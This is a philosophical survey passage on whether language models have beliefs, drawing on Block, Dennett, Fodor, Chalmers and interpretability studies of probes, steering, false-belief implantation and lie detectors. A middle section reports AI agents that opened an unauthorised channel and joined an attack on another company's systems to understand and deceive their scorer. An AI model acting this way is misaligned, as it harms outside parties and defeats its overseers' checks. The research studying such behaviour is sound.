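Block's counterexample is a machine whose programmers have listed every possible conversation, up to a certain length, in which one party always talks sense. When the judge types a remark, the machine finds a conversation that begins with it and prints the next line. When the judge answers, it finds a conversation that begins with all three lines, and so on. The machine always replies sensibly, but Block thought it had the intelligence of a toaster and that any intelligence in its replies belonged to the programmers.

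Peacocke's *Sense and Content* (1983) describes a similar case, in which a computer on Mars controls a human body by radio. For every history of stimulation the body might have, the computer stores what a typical person would do next, and it makes the body do that. Dennett could say that the organic puppets' beliefs really belonged to the Martians who controlled them, but he can't say the same here, because nobody operates the computer.

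It is easy to calculate how long Block's list would be. Suppose that a conversation has 1,000 characters, or fewer than 200 words, and that each is one of 30 symbols. The number of possible strings is

30¹⁰⁰⁰ = 10^(1,000 × log₁₀ 30) ≈ 10^(1,000 × 1.477) = 10¹⁴⁷⁷

The programmers could save space by storing just one sensible reply to each thing the judge might say. But the judge may type anything, and if he types half the characters, he can produce 30⁵⁰⁰ different strings. That is still more than 10⁷³⁸, while physicists usually put the number of atoms in the observable universe at about 10⁸⁰.

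So nobody could ever build the machine. Whether this answers Block depends on what his opponent claims. If she says that thinking just is the capacity to respond sensibly, her claim covers every possible system, and one conceivable exception refutes it. Block held that his machine needed to be possible only in principle. If she says only that sensible behaviour is excellent evidence of thought, a machine that can't exist does little to weaken her claim. Anything that fits into the universe and can talk sensibly about whatever comes up must produce its replies from something vastly smaller than a list of them, so it must exploit regularities of the kind Dennett calls real patterns.

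Dennett needs more than this, because he counts predictability from the intentional stance as enough for belief. He could add that the system must not have stored all its answers in advance. This small change doesn't exclude Rudolfo, the alien tax lawyer, or Block's own Martians, who make films and write for our journals although their psychology works differently from ours. Block agrees that denying the Martians' intelligence would be chauvinism. But the condition concerns what happens inside the system, and Block's main claim was that this matters.

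Hanoch Ben-Yami, in *Behaviorism and psychologism* (2005), agrees that the machine lacks intelligence, but he attributes this to its linguistic behaviour rather than its inner processes. He compares the machine to a man who woos someone with romantic poetry that another man whispers to him. We needn't examine the suitor's brain to know that the eloquence isn't his. The comparison explains well why the machine's replies don't impress us, but it counts the origin of the words as part of the behaviour, and the judge can't observe that origin in the conversation.

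### Shanahan's warning about language models

A language model is a neural network that has learned from vast amounts of text to predict what comes next. It can talk about almost anything, but it is far too small to hold a list like Block's. In *Talking About Large Language Models*, Shanahan (2022) warned against ascribing beliefs to language models too readily. He accepted the intentional stance as shorthand. Saying that a phone thinks it is in the car park, for example, does no harm because nobody takes it literally. But he feared that people would forget they were using shorthand when they talked about language models.

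In Shanahan's example, Alice asks which country is south of Rwanda, and both her friend Bob and a chatbot answer "Burundi". Bob can look at a map, ask someone else or argue about it. The model at the core of the chatbot only predicts which words are likely to follow others. He thought it was a serious mistake to confuse knowing that "Burundi" is likely to follow certain words with knowing where Burundi is. For example, someone can know that "little" usually follows "twinkle, twinkle", but there is no corresponding fact about the world.

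Shanahan distinguished the bare model from the whole system that contains it. He thought ascribing beliefs to the bare model was a category mistake, while ascribing them to the whole system at least made sense. But the simple chatbots of 2022 couldn't check what they said against anything outside themselves. He did not rule out beliefs in more capable systems. Since then, developers have connected models to search engines, cameras and programs they can run. By Shanahan's standard, this makes it more reasonable to ascribe beliefs to the whole system, but not to the bare model.

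The fact that a bare language model only predicts the next word doesn't show that it fails Bennett's condition. A system fails if a single mechanism accounts for just the behaviour that a certain goal unites. Next-word prediction covers more than that, because it describes a model that produces gibberish as well as one that gives good directions. The laws of physics likewise cover everything people do, and Bennett doesn't conclude that people have no goals.

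Shanahan (2024), in *Simulacra as conscious exotica*, asked whether it could ever make sense to call such systems conscious, given that they may only be playing a role. He drew on the later Wittgenstein, who distrusted the idea that something private and hidden settles such questions. In his earlier paper, Shanahan had similarly explained that to ask whether something "really" has beliefs is to ask whether we would still want to use the word once we knew more about the thing. The answer depends partly on us, so this question differs from both Fodor's and Dennett's.

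### A new name for Robespierre

The psychologist Alison Gopnik has argued that language models are a cultural technology, like libraries and printing presses, which pass on what people have written. Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, first defend this view. A photocopy of a biography refers to Shakespeare only because the biographer did. They argue that even a completely new sentence can get its meaning in a similar way, if the model takes its words from people's writing and combines them in a way that depends on how people write intelligibly.

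In a case that is harder to explain, they asked GPT-4 to choose a historical figure, invent a new name for that person and state some true facts about them. It wrote about "Marion Starlight", who played a critical part in the French Revolution, became increasingly paranoid and was executed in the Thermidorian Reaction. The name seems to refer to Robespierre, but presumably nobody had used it for him before, so the model can't have copied the reference from anyone.

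Perhaps some person's intentions gave the name its meaning. Lederman and Mahowald consider four candidates:

- The people who rated the model's answers during training. But a model without this training could probably do the task too.
- The designers. But then the same output might mean something if they wanted a chatbot and nothing if they wanted a tool for measuring how probable sentences are.
- The person who typed the request. But if a random process had happened to produce the same request, the name would still seem to refer to Robespierre.
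- The reader. Lederman and Mahowald find this the most promising answer, but a reader could also understand a sentence that the wind had blown into the sand, and that sentence would mean nothing.

It would be simpler to say that the model intended the name to stand for Robespierre. For an interpretivist, this simplicity is evidence that the model has beliefs and intentions. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that anyone who thinks interpretivism may be true should become more confident that language models have beliefs.

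*The outputs of LLMs are meaningless* reverses the argument. It starts from the premise that language models can't plausibly have the right kinds of intentions, and concludes that what they write has no meaning, although people can learn from it. Both arguments connect meaning with intentions, but they differ over whether it is more certain that "Marion Starlight" refers to somebody or that the model lacks the right kinds of intentions. A realist might try to settle this by looking inside the model for something that connects the new name with what the model has learned about Robespierre. Goldstein and Levinstein (2024), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, consider both inner representations and dispositions to act, and argue that language models meet key conditions of several philosophical theories of representation.

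### Agents that keep their beliefs in a file

The case for beliefs seems stronger if we add memory and goals to the model. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *AI Wellbeing*, discuss the inhabitants of Smallville, a simulated town that Joon Sung Park and colleagues built in 2023. Each inhabitant has a file of English sentences about its past, its goals and what it has observed. A program passes the important sentences to a language model, which draws up a plan for the day, and the inhabitant acts on the plan. One inhabitant, whose goal was to hold a Valentine's Day party, met all the others, invited them and asked what they would like to do there.

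Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue that such agents have beliefs and desires on almost every leading theory. The goal of holding a party explains many conversations that otherwise have little in common, which should satisfy an interpretivist and probably Bennett. The agents also seem to meet Fodor's three conditions, because the sentences in their files can be true or false, affect what the agents do, and let us predict their behavior by reasoning from those sentences. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini remark that the agents even have a language of thought, English. On Schwitzgebel's account, the agents would be borderline believers at best if they can't have conscious experiences. A theory that defines belief by the detailed workings of human psychology might exclude them altogether.

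Toon thinks that when we ascribe a belief to someone, we pretend they have a notebook inside them. In Smallville the notebook is real, a file of English sentences, but it is less clear that the file contains beliefs. A sentence in the file affects what the agent does only because the language model can interpret it, just as a shopping list affects what someone buys only because she can read. Fodor wanted to explain thinking without assuming that anything inside the head understands the inner sentences. In Smallville, most of the intelligence is in the model that reads the file. The agents may therefore meet Fodor's three conditions without thinking in the way his theory describes. The sentences also get their meaning from the conventions of English speakers, so Horst would deny that they can explain how the agents mean anything.

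Chalmers (2026), in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, suggests a way to describe such systems while the dispute goes on. A system has a quasi-belief if we can interpret its behaviour as that of something with the corresponding belief. Chalmers is defining a new term, not offering a theory of belief, so people who doubt that language models have beliefs can still use it. Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, finds it useful to say that the language model Claude quasi-believes in the importance of animal welfare.

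The new term "quasi-belief" is less neutral than it seems, because interpretivists define belief in the same way and the prefix adds nothing for them. The term is useful mainly to people who suspect that belief requires something more. It also doesn't help distinguish a language model from Block's machine, which would have as many quasi-beliefs as the people whose conversation it matched.

### Model, conversation or character

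Anyone who ascribes a belief to a chatbot should also be able to say what has the belief. The model is a very large set of numbers that many computers can use at once. Suppose one user asks it for help with astronomy homework, while another asks it to play a medieval monk. It tells the first that the Earth goes round the sun, and the second that the sun goes round the Earth. If the model is the believer, it either contradicts itself or doesn't believe one of the things it has said. The believer could hardly be one particular computer either, because a company may move a conversation to a different computer between replies.

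Chalmers thinks that when we talk to a chatbot, we are talking to a virtual entity tied to the memory of a single conversation. *Are LLMs persisting interlocutors?* reports his comparison with a shopping cart on Amazon's website. Computers in several places may run the cart, but the customer has one cart containing what she put in it. The same essay contrasts virtual entities with fictional characters such as Frodo. A reader may find Frodo's story moving, but Frodo, unlike a chatbot, can't respond to what the reader says.

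The monk can respond too. A good way to predict his next reply is to ask what a medieval monk would think, so by Dennett's standard the monk's opinions may be a real pattern in the conversation. But an actor also speaks in character, and we don't ascribe Inspector Goole's beliefs to the man who plays him. We can tell the actor's beliefs from Goole's because the actor sometimes stops acting. If the user asks the model to drop the part, it will probably give the same account of the sun as it gave the student. That is a reason to ascribe the modern astronomy to the model and the monk's astronomy only to a character. It isn't conclusive, because the helpful assistant that then answers may be another character, one the developers have trained the model to play by default.

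Some beliefs may belong to the model and others to a conversation. If the student mentions that her exam is on Friday, that fact is available only in her conversation, while the fact that Burundi is south of Rwanda is available in every conversation. An interpretivist can ascribe each belief to whatever it helps us predict. A realist such as Fodor, however, needs a single system in which beliefs and desires combine to cause something. The numbers that make up the model cause nothing until a computer uses them in a conversation, so his best candidate is probably the model running in one conversation, together with any notes it can consult.

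### The motive for an attack

These questions have become practical. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on computer-security tasks found an unauthorised way to communicate, and hundreds of them joined an attack on another company's systems. METR, which evaluates AI systems, sent people to investigate. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (METR, 2026) reports that the attack seemed "primarily motivated by understanding the implementation of the scorer rather than stealing answer keys".

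The scorer was the program that marked the agents' work. Many agents had tasks that turned out to be impossible. They had found another way to produce the right answers, but they wrongly believed the scorer would also check how they had obtained them. The answers alone therefore seemed of little use, so the agents looked for ways to deceive the scorer. METR's investigators based this account on more than 70,000 messages and files and about 1,300 records of individual agents' actions and written reasoning. They relied heavily on AI systems to analyse this material, and they couldn't question the main model involved.

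One of the investigators also wrote about the attack for Planned Obsolescence, and a reader suggested that the agents might simply have been trying very hard to complete their tasks. But this explanation also ascribes a desire to the agents, and it is compatible with METR's. For example, a student who badly wants to pass an exam may therefore want to know how the examiners mark it.

Dennett could accept METR's explanation if it predicts the agents' behavior better than rival explanations. To check, researchers could run new agents in a sealed copy of the test, telling one group exactly how the scorer works and giving another the answers but not the scoring rules. If METR is right, agents that know the rules should lose interest in breaking into other systems, and agents that have only the answers should not. If the original agents mainly wanted the answers, the results should be reversed.

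Bennett would also want to rule out a simple trigger. When the attack began, some agents had been in contact with the others for some hours, and more than nine in ten of these soon joined in. METR attributes this partly to the agents' general inclination to help their peers. If an agent joined whenever it received enough messages of a certain kind, that would explain its part in the attack, and we would not need to say that it wanted to understand the scorer. Researchers could check this by varying the messages and keeping everything else the same.

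METR's statement is about the attack as a whole, and not every agent need have had the motive. A crowd may storm a prison to free someone even if many of its members are only following their friends. The motive might belong to the few agents that organised the work, to the whole group, or to the model that many of the agents shared. An interpretivist could again choose whichever ascription predicts best, but a company that wants to prevent another attack needs to know whether to change the model or the way its agents communicate.

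Fodor would need to find states inside the agents that represented the scorer and helped cause their actions. The agents wrote about the scorer as they reasoned and then acted accordingly. This seems to be ideal evidence of such states, but an agent's written reasoning may fail to show what moved it, just as the man who poisoned Charles may be wrong about his own motive.

A fictionalist can avoid this problem. Mallory (2023), in *Fictionalism about Chatbots*, treats our interactions with chatbots as a kind of make-believe, much as Toon treats talk about people's beliefs. On this view, METR's investigators may have said something true about the agents' conduct by speaking as if the agents had motives. The table shows how each view might interpret METR's claim and what would refute it under that interpretation.

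| View | What the claim means | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Fodor's realism | States inside the agents represented the scorer and helped to cause the attack | No such states existed, or changing them would not have changed what the agents did |
| Dennett's intentional stance | The agents' behaviour is easiest to predict if we suppose that they wanted to understand the scorer | A different desire predicts their behaviour better, including in new tests |
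| Bennett's unity condition | This desire unites behaviour that no single mechanism unites | One kind of trigger accounts for all of it |
| Schwitzgebel's dispositionalism | The agents largely fitted the stereotype of someone who wants to understand the scorer | They would have ignored information about the scorer if someone had offered it |
| Fictionalism, as in Toon and Mallory | The agents' conduct makes it appropriate to pretend that they had this motive | Their conduct fits a different pretence better |
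| Churchland's eliminativism | Taken literally, the claim is false, though it may roughly summarise what the networks did | The claim is false from the start, unless a mature science of such systems turns out to need desires |
| Chalmers's quasi-interpretivism | The agents had a quasi-desire to understand the scorer | The same evidence as for Dennett |

Suppose the agents that knew the scoring rules did lose interest in breaking into other systems. Dennett, Schwitzgebel and Toon could all take this as support for METR's claim. Fodor would still ask whether the same representation of the scorer caused both what the agents wrote and what they did. If different states caused their words and their actions, the developers might change everything the agents wrote about the scorer without changing how they attacked.

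## What experiments on language models show about inner beliefs

Researchers can't yet change Henry's belief about his car keys without changing his other beliefs. They can try something like this with a language model, because they can read and change every number in the network and restart it from the same state as often as they like.

### Reading activations and changing them

A language model turns each word, or piece of a word, into a long list of numbers, called activations, which each layer of the network then changes. A probe is a small separate program that uses only the activations at one layer to predict whether the statement the model has just processed is true. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, compare this to using a brain scan to tell whether someone believes the claim they are thinking about.

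Real activations contain thousands of numbers, but suppose there were only two, h₁ and h₂. A simple probe multiplies each by a weight, adds a constant b and converts the total into a probability that the statement is true:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + b))

Researchers find the weights by giving the probe many statements already labelled true or false. If training produces the weights 2 and −1 and a constant of 0, the probe might give these readings:

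"Paris is in France", activations (2, 1): 2 × 2 − 1 × 1 = 3, so p = 0.95

"Paris is in Spain", activations (0, 2): 2 × 0 − 1 × 2 = −2, so p = 0.12

The weights (2, −1) define a direction, and the further a statement's activations lie in that direction, the more likely the probe is to classify it as true. If the model itself uses this direction to mark the statements it treats as true, the direction plays the role of Fodor's belief box.

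A successful probe shows that the activations carry information about truth, but not that the model uses it. Similarly, a doctor can estimate a child's age from a hand X-ray, though the child doesn't use her bones to keep track of her age. To test whether the model uses the information, researchers steer it. They add a multiple of the direction to the activations as the model runs, and see how its output changes. If we add (2, −1) to the activations for "Paris is in Spain", we get (2, 1), which the probe classifies as true. If the model also starts to recommend Spain to someone who wants to see the Eiffel Tower, it was probably using the information the probe found.

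Herrmann and Levinstein give an imaginary example similar to the neighbour's. Someone tells a model that it is raining and asks whether to take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple, and the model recommends the umbrella. Researchers then shift the activations for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards falsity. If the model then recommends the newspaper, that is evidence that it had been using a representation of that fact.

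A realist like Fodor would predict that any model with beliefs has internal states that encode them. These states should survive a change of wording, and altering one should change what the model says, infers and does. Dennett's view predicts only that we can forecast the model's output by ascribing beliefs to it, including in situations we haven't tried yet. Both predictions can be true, so steering can't refute Dennett. He could treat a truth direction as part of the mechanism that produces the pattern. If ascriptions predicted well but nobody could find any such state, that would be a bigger problem for the realist than for Dennett. It would count against Dennett's view if the output depended so much on the wording of the question that no ascription predicted it.

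### Probes that failed on the word "not"

The early results were discouraging. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, tested two methods that other researchers had proposed for reading a model's beliefs. Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell had trained probes on labelled statements such as "Paris is the capital of France" and "Penguins can fly", none of them negated. When Levinstein and Herrmann added sentences such as "Penguins cannot fly", accuracy on a set of common facts fell from over 80 per cent to between 40 and 60 per cent, about the same as guessing. This happened even when they trained the probes on some other negated sentences, so the probes had not been detecting what the model believed about these facts.

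Collin Burns and colleagues had searched, without using labels, for a direction that gives a statement and its negation probabilities adding up to 1, as a coherent person's degrees of belief would. Levinstein and Herrmann found this method fragile too, and argued that many properties other than truth would satisfy it. In the Sherlock Holmes stories, for example, either Holmes lives in Baker Street or he doesn't, so "true in the stories" passes the test as well as "true" does. Labelled statements have a similar weakness. Researchers can only use settled facts as examples, and most settled facts are also easy to check online, so a probe might learn to detect whether a statement is easy to check instead of whether it is true.

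These failures show that two ways of looking for beliefs in the models didn't work, not that the models lacked beliefs. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2025), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, also blame flawed assumptions in the existing methods, and propose a probe that sorts statements into more than two classes.

### Four criteria for a belief-like representation

In their 2024 paper, Herrmann and Levinstein set out four things to look for in a candidate representation:

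- accuracy: it marks mostly truths as true, on questions the model should be able to get right;
- coherence: it treats a statement and its negation as opposites, gives the same verdict on a paraphrase, and also works for combinations of statements;
- uniformity: researchers can read it in the same way whether the subject is cities, numbers or people;
- use: the model relies on it, in the way one relies on a belief, to determine what to write.

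A representation can meet each of these requirements to a greater or lesser degree. Herrmann and Levinstein require accuracy because a model's true beliefs should help explain why it performs so well, and they compare this to Davidson's assumption that a speaker is mostly right. They look inside the model partly because the neighbour's method of offering bets won't work, since nobody can pay a language model and it isn't clear that it would care about money.

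Herrmann and Levinstein acknowledge that on many accounts of belief, including those based on Savage's theorem, a believer needs no inner representation of truth. Their criteria describe the kind of representation that would most help someone read a model's beliefs. Accuracy and coherence are evidence that a state has the right content, and use is evidence that it helps cause the model's behavior. Uniformity is mainly a convenience, since Henry might store what he knows about his keys differently from what he knows about arithmetic and still believe both.

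There is some evidence on the last two criteria, uniformity and use. Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark found that the truth direction for plain statements about cities differed from the one for negated statements about them, which counts against uniformity. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (Sturgeon, Africa and Black, 2026) cites, as evidence of use, an experiment in which Kenneth Li and colleagues made models more truthful by pushing their activations along a truth direction. This is good evidence of an inner state that affects what a model asserts. But a belief should also affect what the believer infers and does, and checking whether a model answers questions truthfully tests only a small part of that.

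Herrmann and Levinstein leave open whether a model's beliefs must also last. People's beliefs about most things stay the same from day to day, and we would find it hard to ascribe beliefs to someone who changed all their opinions whenever they met someone new.

### Teaching a model that cakes bake at 450 degrees

When Ramsey, Stich and Garon compared two small networks, they could have learned more by teaching an already trained network one extra sentence. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, did something similar with Llama 3.3 70B, a large language model. They implanted 24 false claims, one at a time. Some were plausible, such as a false report about a recent event, and others were absurd, such as that gravity weakens with the cube of distance. One was that cakes normally bake at 450°F, when the usual temperature is 350°F. They compared three methods:

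- prompting, for which they wrote 20 persuasive sets of instructions and kept the most effective;
- editing, which directly alters the parts of the network that link a subject to a fact;
- training on 40,000 invented documents, such as news articles and textbook passages, that treat the claim as true, mixed with 40,000 ordinary web texts.

The researchers then gave the model tasks in which the claim was relevant but not mentioned, such as programming a smart oven or estimating a bakery's maintenance budget, which depends on how hot the ovens run. They also challenged the claim directly. In one test, they told the model that it had just been trained on something false and should answer from first principles. In another, they had a second model argue against the claim over four turns of conversation.

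Both the prompted models and the models trained on documents relied on the false claims in these tasks. The prompted models often gave up the claims under pressure, while the models trained on documents usually kept them and sometimes tried to persuade their opponent. Editing worked badly throughout. The absurd claims were harder to implant. The model that had learned the false law of gravity used it to solve physics problems but identified it as a mistake when asked to criticise a text that stated it, which Schwitzgebel could call in-between believing.

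Slocum and colleagues also trained probes on ordinary facts. These generally classified the implanted claims as true and the facts they had replaced as false. But they did the same for the prompted models, which readily abandoned the claims, so a probe can classify a claim as true even when the model is easily talked out of it. In a stricter test on a smaller model, they trained a probe specifically to distinguish implanted falsehoods from truths. It identified most of the falsehoods, but missed every one about events after the model's original training and three of the five about earlier events. Even where it succeeded, the probe may have detected only that the invented documents contained unusually many expressions of surprise.

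The experiment produced a wide and fairly consistent pattern in the model's output, as well as inner states that carry the right content, but it didn't show that the model uses those states. Training on the documents changed many connections at once, and the changes that affected the probe's reading may be different from those that affected the oven program. To show that the model uses the states, someone would have to steer it along the probe's direction and see whether the program went back to 350 degrees.

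Henry's other beliefs were also supposed to stay the same. When the model was trained without the web texts and without a special marker at the start of each invented document, it tended to bring up the implanted claim in answer to unrelated questions. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (Sutradhar and Roger, 2026) reports that models trained on documents about a single false claim also became worse at telling real things from invented ones, such as a river that doesn't exist.

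### Belief on request

Sutradhar and Roger wanted a single model that would believe any claim they placed in a marked part of its prompt. They trained Qwen3-8B on documents about many false claims, each document preceded by its claim. They then tested it on new claims, such as that New York City is the capital of Canada and lies in the Himalayas, and counted how often it acted on the claim without mentioning where the claim came from. On simple questions, the rate was 9 per cent before training, 65 per cent after training on 100 claims and 86 per cent after 10,000.

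The trained model might only have been playing along, so Sutradhar and Roger looked inside it with the Jacobian lens, a method Wes Gurnee and colleagues introduced in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026). At each layer, the lens estimates how the activations affect the model's final layer, and so which words they make more likely. Sutradhar and Roger measured how strongly words such as "false" and "wrong" came up while the model was answering. In the original model, these words came up much more when the claim in the prompt was false. In the trained model, they came up no more for a false claim in the marked place than for a true one.

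This is evidence that the trained model wasn't secretly rejecting the claim, but not rejecting a claim isn't the same as believing it. A novelist can describe an imaginary city without thinking "false" at every sentence. Sutradhar and Roger also trained the model further, rewarding it for acting on the claim without mentioning its source. This raised the rate on some tests, but they warn that the model may only have learned to stop mentioning the source. The results show a regularity in the model's output and the absence of one sign of disbelief, but they don't identify a state that is the belief about New York.

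According to MindBlog's *Do Language Models Have a Global Workspace?* (2026), the lens also picks out concepts that a model is ready to put into words, by measuring how activations affect later output on average across many contexts. Dehaene and Naccache (2026), in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, say that Gurnee and colleagues located these representations in a band of middle layers. Because the lens selects states by their effects on what the model writes, these states seem to have content and to be used, at least on average. But having the concept of rain ready is not the same as believing that it will rain, since someone who hopes for rain or denies that it is coming has the same concept ready.

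### When the reading changes with the conversation

A realist would expect a model that believes sound can't travel through a vacuum to keep believing it when someone changes the subject. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) tested such expectations on Google's Gemma 3 in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*. They asked the model yes-or-no questions, supplied each possible answer in turn, and used a probe to measure how factual the model represented it to be.

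Lampinen and colleagues first told the model that it was "opposite day" and that it should give the opposite of each real answer. Its accuracy on general questions fell from 99 per cent to 11.8 per cent. The probe also reversed, scoring false answers as more factual than true ones. Perhaps it had only detected which answer the model was supposed to give. They therefore trained a new probe on examples from both ordinary and opposite-day prompts, so that it would track the facts in both.

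They then replayed two long conversations to the model as if it had taken part in them. In one, a chatbot discusses its own consciousness. In the other, it praises the spiritual power of chakras and ends by calling itself a god. The table shows the percentage of questions the model answered correctly.

| Questions | With no conversation | After the conversation |
|---|---|---|
| General facts, consciousness conversation | 99.0 | 95.0 |
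| General facts, chakras conversation | 99.0 | 95.0 |
| Consciousness | 86.4 | 36.4 |
| Chakras | 77.8 | 0 |

The new probe's readings also changed little for general facts but reversed for the subject of the conversation. When the researchers replayed a debate in which two copies of a model argued about whether they were conscious, the reading switched back and forth with the speaker. A science-fiction story about a civilisation inside the sun had hardly any effect, presumably because it was plainly a story. In a separate test, steering the model in the same direction sometimes had opposite effects at different points in a conversation.

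Lampinen and colleagues suggest that the model was playing a role and that its beliefs had not fundamentally changed. If so, the probe detects a state whose content is closer to "true for the part I am playing" than to "true". Shaun Nichols and Stich proposed in 2000 that people similarly keep what they are pretending in a "possible world box", separate from their beliefs, so that an actor can work out what Inspector Goole would do next without coming to believe that he is Goole. A probe may be unable to distinguish this kind of pretence from belief. The experiment also didn't establish that the model uses the states the probe detects, because the researchers steered the model at different places in the text from those where they applied the probe.

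Sturgeon and colleagues found that some role-play hardly moves a truth probe at all. They had Llama 3.3 70B play 15 historical characters and tested it on claims that people of the time accepted and we reject, such as that the "luminiferous aether" carries light waves. With suitable instructions, the model always identified itself as the character, but its internal representation of truth changed little. They then compared three kinds of training:

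- examples of the character answering questions;
- "open character training", in which the model also learns from a written account of the character's outlook and from describing itself as the character;
- training that produces "emergent misalignment", in which a narrow set of bad examples makes a model behave badly on many subjects.

The researchers measured how far the probe's reading of false claims had moved on a scale where 0 is the average reading for false statements and 1 is the average for true ones. They also had the model assert a false claim, told it that many experts disagreed, and recorded whether it kept asserting the claim. They then checked whether it reasoned from the claim when answering another question.

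| Training | Shift in the probe's reading | Stood by the claim | Reasoned from it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examples in character | 0.05 | 14% | 35% |
| Open character training | 0.12 | 62% | 70% |
| Emergent misalignment | 0.28 | 56% | 82% |

The misaligned model faced different claims, including denials of historical atrocities, so its results are not strictly comparable with the others. But its behaviour showed roughly as much commitment as the behaviour of the model with open character training, while its probe reading moved more than twice as far. An interpretivist would say that the two models believed their claims about equally firmly, but a realist who trusted the probe would disagree. Sturgeon and colleagues acknowledge that the probe may be tracking something other than belief, such as how likely a statement is to appear in a text. They use "belief" in the spirit of Dennett's intentional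 stance and don't claim that the model literally has beliefs.

It isn't clear why the probe's reading reversed in Lampinen's experiment but hardly moved when Sturgeon and colleagues gave their model a character to play. The two groups used different models, topics and probes. Lampinen's model had apparently spent a long conversation taking a position, whereas Sturgeon's had received instructions. Until someone varies these factors one at a time, we can't tell from either experiment how a truth direction generally behaves during role-play.

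### Lying, pretending and changing one's mind

Engineers want to use probes to catch models that deceive them. To test these probes, they need examples in which a model has certainly said something it doesn't believe. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), who adopt Dennett's view of belief, argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that nobody has a good enough set of such examples.

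In one example from a set of tests called MASK, a model has to play a secret-service agent who guards classified documents and has reason to hide a security breach from the President. Google's Gemini answered that all the documents were secure, and added descriptions of the agent's posture and unwavering gaze. The test counts this answer as dishonest, but the answer looks more like fiction, and an author who writes a lie for a character isn't lying.

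In another example, the researchers told Gemini that it was Qwen, a model made by a different company. When they later told it that it could stop role-playing and asked it to describe itself, it generally still claimed to be Qwen. In the MASK tests, Gemini nearly always identified itself as Gemini again after the same request. The claim to be Qwen didn't last when the instruction was "Pretend you are Qwen" either. Smith and colleagues suggest that telling Gemini it was Qwen had changed what it believed about itself, in which case it was mistaken, not lying.

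An instrumentalist can use this to tell pretending from believing without looking inside the model, because a model that believes something won't drop it when told it may stop pretending. But the evidence covers only what the model wrote, so a realist might suspect that Gemini was following a persistent habit and still represented itself as Gemini somewhere in the network.

Smith and colleagues also explain why we learn less about a model from its behaviour than we do about an animal. We can often work out a creature's beliefs, desires or actions if we know the other two. We know roughly what a dog wants, so we can infer what it believes from what it does. But we are unsure of both a language model's beliefs and its desires. In plain conversation, its words are also its only actions, so we can't check whether it says one thing and does another. Agents that run programs and use tools should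 be easier to interpret because we can compare their words with their other actions, though their behaviour is also harder to explain.

A lie detector based on activations can work only if different lies have something in common inside the model, so it needs realism to be true in at least one respect. Smith and colleagues point out that it would find nothing useful in Block's machine, which looks up every reply in a list. They also imagine a chess program that often attacks by moving one piece out of another's way. An opponent can learn to expect this tactic, but the program may contain nothing that represents it, because each attack emerges separately from the search for good moves. The example resembles Dennett's chess program, which was described as wanting to get its queen out early. If deception in language models works the same way, ascriptions of lies could be true and useful even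 though no probe would detect the lies.

Cooney (2026), in *Did you lie?*, tested four of the latest detectors on 13 models trained to have hidden beliefs, which he had confirmed from the models' written reasoning. When models were instructed to lie, all four detectors had done better with more capable models. On the 13 trained models, every detector that relied on activations or word probabilities did much worse. One that read the models' reasoning scored 0.82, where guessing would score 0.5, partly because he had chosen models whose beliefs appeared in their reasoning. He concludes that current detectors can't support confident claims about what models believe. The results are evidence that these detectors don't reliably detect beliefs, but not that models have no inner beliefs.

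### Fitting beliefs and utilities to what models write

Researchers can also test the instrumentalist's prediction directly. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) asked whether a single number inferred from a model's output, interpreted as a degree of belief, helps an observer predict the model's responses to new prompts. For example, an observer might estimate from a model's answers that its degree of belief in rain is 0.7, then check whether it advises a walker to take an umbrella when the odds favour doing so. They report that this method works well for highly capable models and generally improves with capability.

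Dennett would expect this of a believer, and it counts against the suspicion that a model's answers are too erratic for the word "belief" to be useful. But it shows only a regularity in what the models write. The number could summarise the effect of a single inner state that causes all the responses, or the joint effect of many states.

In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mantas Mazeika and colleagues asked models to choose between outcomes in a wide range of scenarios and checked whether one utility function could account for the choices. Suppose a model prefers A to B in 80 per cent of trials, and B to C in 80 per cent. On one standard method, an 80 per cent preference corresponds to a utility gap of 0.84. The gap between A and C should then be 1.68, so the model should prefer A to C in about 95 per cent of trials. If it prefers C to A instead, no set of utilities fits its choices. Mazeika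 and colleagues report that more capable models make increasingly coherent choices, and they describe the result as an emergent value system.

Coherent choices again show a regularity in outputs, and representation theorems don't show that an inner state produces it. The model also makes these choices by answering questions about what it would prefer, and it may act differently when carrying out a task. Herrmann and Levinstein doubt that language models clearly have preferences, and that we could find stable beliefs from their behaviour alone.

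The utilities may also not hold beyond the prompts used to measure them. In the opposite-day experiment, Lampinen and colleagues found that an "ethics" direction in Gemma reversed along with the one for factuality. This is only indirect evidence, because they didn't fit utilities to Gemma's choices. Still, it is a reason to measure a model's utilities again after a long conversation or in a different role before treating them as the model's own. If the utilities changed completely, Dennett could ascribe different desires to the model at different times, but the ascriptions would predict much less.

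### A log of a machine's thoughts

In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Chalmers sets researchers the more ambitious goal of building a "thought logging" system, which would record as many as possible of an AI system's propositional attitudes over time. It would take facts about the algorithm the system is running, and perhaps about its surroundings, and list what the system currently believes, wants and so on. For one of the agents that attacked another company in July 2026, the log might have included the false belief that the scorer checked how the agent had obtained its answers.

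The reference to surroundings allows for cases like Twin Earth, where two identical brains have thoughts about different liquids. Chalmers would also include attitudes other than the familiar human ones. But the programme assumes there are facts about which attitudes a system has, and that someone who knew enough about its algorithm and surroundings could work them out. Dennett might accept this for most beliefs, since the algorithm determines how the system would behave. In a case like Ella's, where two sets of ascriptions fit equally well, he would say the log should list both or leave the disputed entries blank.

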